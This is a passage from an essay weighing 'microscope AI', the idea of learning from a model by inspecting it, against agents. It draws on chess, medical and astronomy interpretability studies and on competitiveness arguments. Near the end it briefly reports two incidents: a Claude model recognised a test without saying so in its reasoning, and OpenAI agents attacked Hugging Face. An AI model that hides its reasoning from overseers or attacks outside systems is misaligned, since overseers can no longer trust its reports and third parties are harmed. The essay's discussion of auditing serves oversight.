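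They then turned each surviving concept into a set of chess puzzles whose solutions all depend on it. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and described this one roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board.

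Four top grandmasters, among them former and current world champions, tried puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves and then took another test. The results suggest they got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments showed they understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines them more freely.

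The evidence for learning is limited. Only four people took part, and any improvement in their scores after teaching could have come from practice with unusual puzzles rather than from learning a new concept. The test also measured how well they agreed with AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

AlphaZero is also an odd choice for microscope AI, because it is an agent that searches for good moves and would fail Hubinger's check. The researchers used that search to find the concepts and used AlphaZero's internals to help group positions, but the grandmasters learned from its moves and did not see the vectors. The study is evidence that people can extract unfamiliar knowledge from a superhuman system, but much weaker evidence that they can do so from a model that neither acts nor optimizes.

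### Reading scientific models

Scientific models are closer to what Olah had in mind, because researchers train them on data about nature and want to know what the models have learned. In January 2026 Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, published a study of Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, and the company Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of epigenetic data. Epigenetic data record chemical marks on DNA as well as its sequence.

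Goodfire looked for the signals that Pleiades relied on and identified the length of the DNA fragments as one of them. The researchers then trained a much simpler model on fragment length alone. Its AUROC was 0.78, which means that it ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it 78% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. This is a good example of what a microscope is for, because doctors could measure fragment length and test its value without using Pleiades.

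Goodfire calls the work a pilot study, and a score of 0.78 doesn't show that fragment length is related to the cause of the disease. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells interpretability and its account of the project presents Prima Mente as a customer.

A Stanford-led team tested a similar approach on many more patients. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They checked each feature against 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years later, 604,185 combinations in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30,000 of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of combinations. That left 4,463 associations involving 397 features.

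The researchers looked for the same associations in other patients. About 69% held up in a separate group from the original site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of those based on scans and reports held up. Many of the associations were already well known, such as a feature for cirrhosis that predicted liver cancer in all four groups. But radiologists had not consistently recorded nearly half of the high-risk features found in the scans, and these seem the most likely place to find something new. The associations could still reflect other illnesses or the way hospitals record diagnoses, though the team adjusted for some of these factors.

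An example from astronomy is less encouraging. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance. Some of the researchers work at Polymathic AI, which built the model. AION-1 accounts for 87% of the variation in redshift from brightness measurements alone, and 93% when images are added. The researchers wanted to know what the model gets from the images.

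The researchers traced most of the improvement to a single attention head, a component that moves information between parts of the input. Disabling the other heads in the same block left nearly all of the improvement intact. The head matters most for dusty galaxies, but none of the astrophysical operations they tested explains what it computes. It might perform an operation that astronomers have no name for, or the tools might be too weak to reveal a familiar one. Either way, locating the head is of little use for microscope AI if nobody can understand what it computes.

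Another head encodes a galaxy's apparent size better than the others in its block, and it appears to compute that size. Yet removing it barely changes the redshift estimates. The model does use size, because its accuracy drops sharply when the researchers replace each galaxy's image with a compact blob, but the information is spread over several heads. A researcher who relied on the clearest signal would have misunderstood how the model works.

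### Accurate predictions without the mechanism

Even perfect tools can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that this is the main obstacle to using interpretability for scientific discovery. Their starkest example is a study in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing showed that they had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, so a person looking inside them would not find the law of gravity.

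Biology has produced similar results. Geneformer and scGPT are models trained on data about gene activity in single cells. One study found that their attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Another found that such models predict the effects of disturbing a cell no better than simpler methods do. This would be a serious failing in a microscope for medicine, because drug developers need to know what an intervention will do.

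In 2019 Byrnes hoped that Olah's team would extract causal relationships as well as features, and Hubinger said they were working on it. The single-cell results suggest that some models may have no such relationships to extract. Prediction doesn't always require them. Posner and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy, in which one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, although only the flagpole explains the shadow. A model could predict either perfectly without representing which causes which.

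They conclude that interpretability is about "the model, not the world", and that researchers can't add an explanation after training if training never encouraged one. This goes too far if it means that inspecting a model can't teach people anything about the world. They themselves report that sparse autoencoders have recovered binding sites and structural motifs from protein models, and these are real parts of proteins. Fragment length and the features in *Glyph* are also properties that researchers can measure in patients. The objection does establish that whatever someone reads out of a model is a hypothesis that people have to test on the world, usually with an experiment if it is about causes.

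The objection is weaker against Olah's original telescope analogy than against the 2019 proposal. Genes that are active together are a real pattern in the data, and people can learn about the data from a model that represents that pattern. The objection also doesn't apply to auditing, because an auditor wants to know about the model. If an inspection shows that a model predicts orbits without Newton's laws, that is a good reason not to rely on it to guide a spacecraft.

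Posner and colleagues would rather train models from the start to store what they learn as reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some entities and a rule for how those entities change. They call such models "mechanistic world models", and so far the idea is mainly a blueprint. If it worked, it would improve the first step of Hubinger's procedure and give people a better reason to carry out the rest.

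## Could microscopes compete with agents?

Olah thought microscopes probably couldn't compete with agents. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he mostly agreed with Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat AI systems that only supply information, so he bet mainly on his other three routes. He still objected to how readily people in AI safety had accepted agents. They warned against races in which developers cut corners, yet seemed to assume that somebody had to build agents. Olah said no universal law required it. He thought agents looked like the default partly because many people who think about AGI see them as the shortest path.

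### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that AGI could be a tool like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. This step may be a small change for a programmer, but Gwern thinks it matters a lot to users, because they want to reach their destination rather than just get good directions.

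Gwern's economic argument is that people slow the system down, and that this matters more as AI improves. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a task and a person spends one hour checking it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in about five minutes, and removing the person makes the process twelve times faster. His own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make trading more than twice as fast.

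People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

These objections apply more strongly to microscopes than to tools. A tool gives people an answer to approve, while people using a microscope have to find the relevant knowledge, understand it and work out what to do.

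Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below it. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, but only about ten if it picks the points itself, because it can halve the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a gain of this kind on a toy problem. For a permitted error ε, the number of examples needed falls from being proportional to 1/ε to being proportional to log(1/ε). He also points to AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. He concedes that such methods are harder to build and can need far more computing power in training.

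But Gwern defines action broadly. His list includes attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and automated searches for better network designs. A developer could use these techniques to train a predictor and then study it as a microscope. A pure predictor can't get the benefit of acting in an environment, though, and that may matter most. The unfamiliar chess ideas that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters came from AlphaZero, another program that learned by playing itself.

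### Cheap to train, slow to use

In 2020, Hubinger split competitiveness into two questions. Training competitiveness is whether a way of producing advanced AI costs no more than the alternatives. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

A microscope AI is a predictor that learns from existing data, and Hubinger took the success of GPT-2, an early language model, as a sign that training powerful predictors would be competitive. But developers must also extract the predictor's knowledge, and he could not say how many resources that would take.

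Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, has given a reason to hope that interpreting models will become easier. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*, he debates Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticised most of the arguments for interpretability as a route to safety. Bushnaq points out that a polynomial with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit the training text and still do terribly on new text. GPT-3 copes with new text, so he infers that it contains something much simpler than its weights suggest. He expects researchers to find unknown algorithms for processing language in GPT-3 and to write them out as ordinary programs.

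This is a good reason to think that a short description exists, but one can still be very hard to find. Bushnaq himself said that interpretability at the time had basically no practical use. Segerie thought it would be easier to write such a program from scratch. He also warned that anyone who had the program could optimise it and build stronger AI, so easier extraction might help agents as much as microscopes.

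Microscopes would find it harder to compete with agents on performance. Hubinger thought they would be little use for fine motor control, or for large numbers of small decisions where paying a person to make each one is too expensive. He thought they had a real chance where people need only a few high-quality decisions, such as in running a company or doing AI research. Customers might even pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people.

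The following figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the number of decisions. A company pays its staff $60 an hour and uses a microscope for two kinds of choice:

| | Strategic choices | Routine choices |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 a year | 1 million a day |
| Human time for each | 500 hours | 30 seconds |
| Total human time | 5,000 hours a year | about 8,300 hours a day |
| Staff cost for each | $30,000 | $0.50 |

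If a strategic choice is worth millions of dollars, $30,000 is a small price for keeping people in charge. Routine choices would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and many are worth less than 50 cents each. An agent that made those choices equally well would easily win. It could also win some strategic choices because it is faster, since ten people would need more than a week to put in 500 hours.

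Microscopes could still help with routine work if people used them to write a rule that ordinary software can follow. Goodfire's simple model based on DNA fragment length is an example. If 5,000 hours of study produced such a rule, the staff cost over a year would be less than a tenth of a cent per choice. This approach works only when most of the useful knowledge fits into a simple rule. Otherwise, the company would need the large model again.

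Developers have since begun to hand AI research, one of Hubinger's two promising cases, to agents. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, though the exact figure may be unreliable because the company is measuring its own product. Research involves many small decisions about code and experiments and a few large ones about direction, and agents have an obvious advantage in the small ones. Microscopes might still be competitive for choosing a direction, but agents seem to be stronger competitors in AI research than Hubinger hoped.

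### Asking instead of inspecting

Even when people want knowledge rather than action, they may not need a microscope. Segerie observed that Go players learn from the moves programs make, not from the programs' weights. He doubted that people could learn radically new things from weights when they already find it hard to learn from textbooks.

Segerie also doubted that a pure predictor would contain much worth extracting. People can already look up facts that are on the internet, and discovering new ones usually takes experiments or active reasoning, which would make the system doing it an agent. A model might still absorb knowledge that is implicit in its training data just by learning to predict. But Segerie suspected that a model able to discover deep truths this way would have to be more capable than one that explores, and so perhaps too dangerous to build. He called this reasoning fuzzy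 and said he was quite uncertain.

The last step is the least convincing. *Glyph* used models that were nowhere near dangerous to find features in CT scans that predicted disease and that radiologists had not consistently recorded. Patterns that don't take genius to find can still go unnoticed because nobody has compared enough scans.

The replies mostly defended interpretability in general. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Another commenter also saw value in interpretability but was not optimistic about microscope AI. Segerie later praised the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues, but expected general-purpose AI to make such work obsolete by teaching people the concepts directly.

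For language models this is a serious objection. Anyone can ask a model a question and follow up, while inspecting the model takes specialists and a lot of time. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, so in their field inspection would add work but little benefit. Most fields have no such way to check answers, but knowledge from a microscope also needs testing.

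Asking a model to explain its answers works less well for scientific models that don't use language. Nobody can ask Pleiades, which analyzes fragments of DNA, why it predicts that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. Segerie aimed his criticism at models like GPT and explicitly excluded small ones, so it doesn't apply to much of this scientific work.

Asking a model questions also works only if it answers honestly. Segerie discusses a method by Burns and colleagues for finding a direction inside a language model that separates true statements from false ones. He thought the method barely improved on the model's own next-word predictions and expected written step-by-step reasoning to do much better. He may be right about accuracy, but written reasoning can leave things out, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. A developer who worries about such omissions has a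 reason to look inside the model, though to audit it rather than to learn about the world.

### A change of direction, or a long lead

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes two ways people might use microscopes even though agents are more competitive. One is that the field could turn away from agents, which Olah had not entirely given up hope of. He thought researchers without much computing power could still do important work in interpretability, where impressive results seemed easy to achieve. He also thought interpretability would attract people because it is close to traditional science.

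Many people did take up interpretability. Segerie complained in 2023 that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of Arena, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. He added that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that every leading AI lab had a team working out what its own AI was doing. Google DeepMind calls its tools "a microscope", but it uses them for auditing, to look for differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

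So the field has taken up interpretability without giving up agents. If Gwern is right that customers want agents, researchers' interests were never the main obstacle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the same explanation for why labs build agents. It adds that developers can't simply choose to make docile tools, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. This is less of a problem for a microscope, which only has to predict well, but a developer who limits an AI to prediction gives up much of what customers would pay for.

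The other possibility is that the largest AI coalition gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can accept being slower. With very good interpretability tools, it might rely on microscopes for quite some time, which it could use to learn how to align agents or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could challenge it. Hubinger doesn't mark this idea as his own, so it is presumably part of his account of Olah's views.

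How long the lead would last depends on how much slower microscopes are than agents. Say the coalition is 12 months ahead of a rival that uses agents. If microscopes let it advance at three-quarters of the rival's speed, the rival catches up after 48 months. At half the speed, this takes 24 months, and at a quarter, it takes 16. Agents that do AI research would shorten these times by speeding up the rival. The coalition would therefore need either an enormous lead or microscopes that were already fairly competitive.

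If the leading developers all agreed to slow down, they could gain time without any of them being far ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI progress was "inexorable" and that people could steer it but not stop it. But in September 2026 he called for the industry to pace frontier development by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. None of these steps would replace agents. OpenAI had already slowed its most advanced training after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Axios reports that it did so to put stronger security in place.

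An agreement of this kind would still make microscopes more practical, because a developer using a slow method falls less far behind when its rivals are slow too. But someone would have to choose to spend the extra time on microscopes, and the same researchers are needed more urgently for auditing. Hubinger, who now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability, to keep up.
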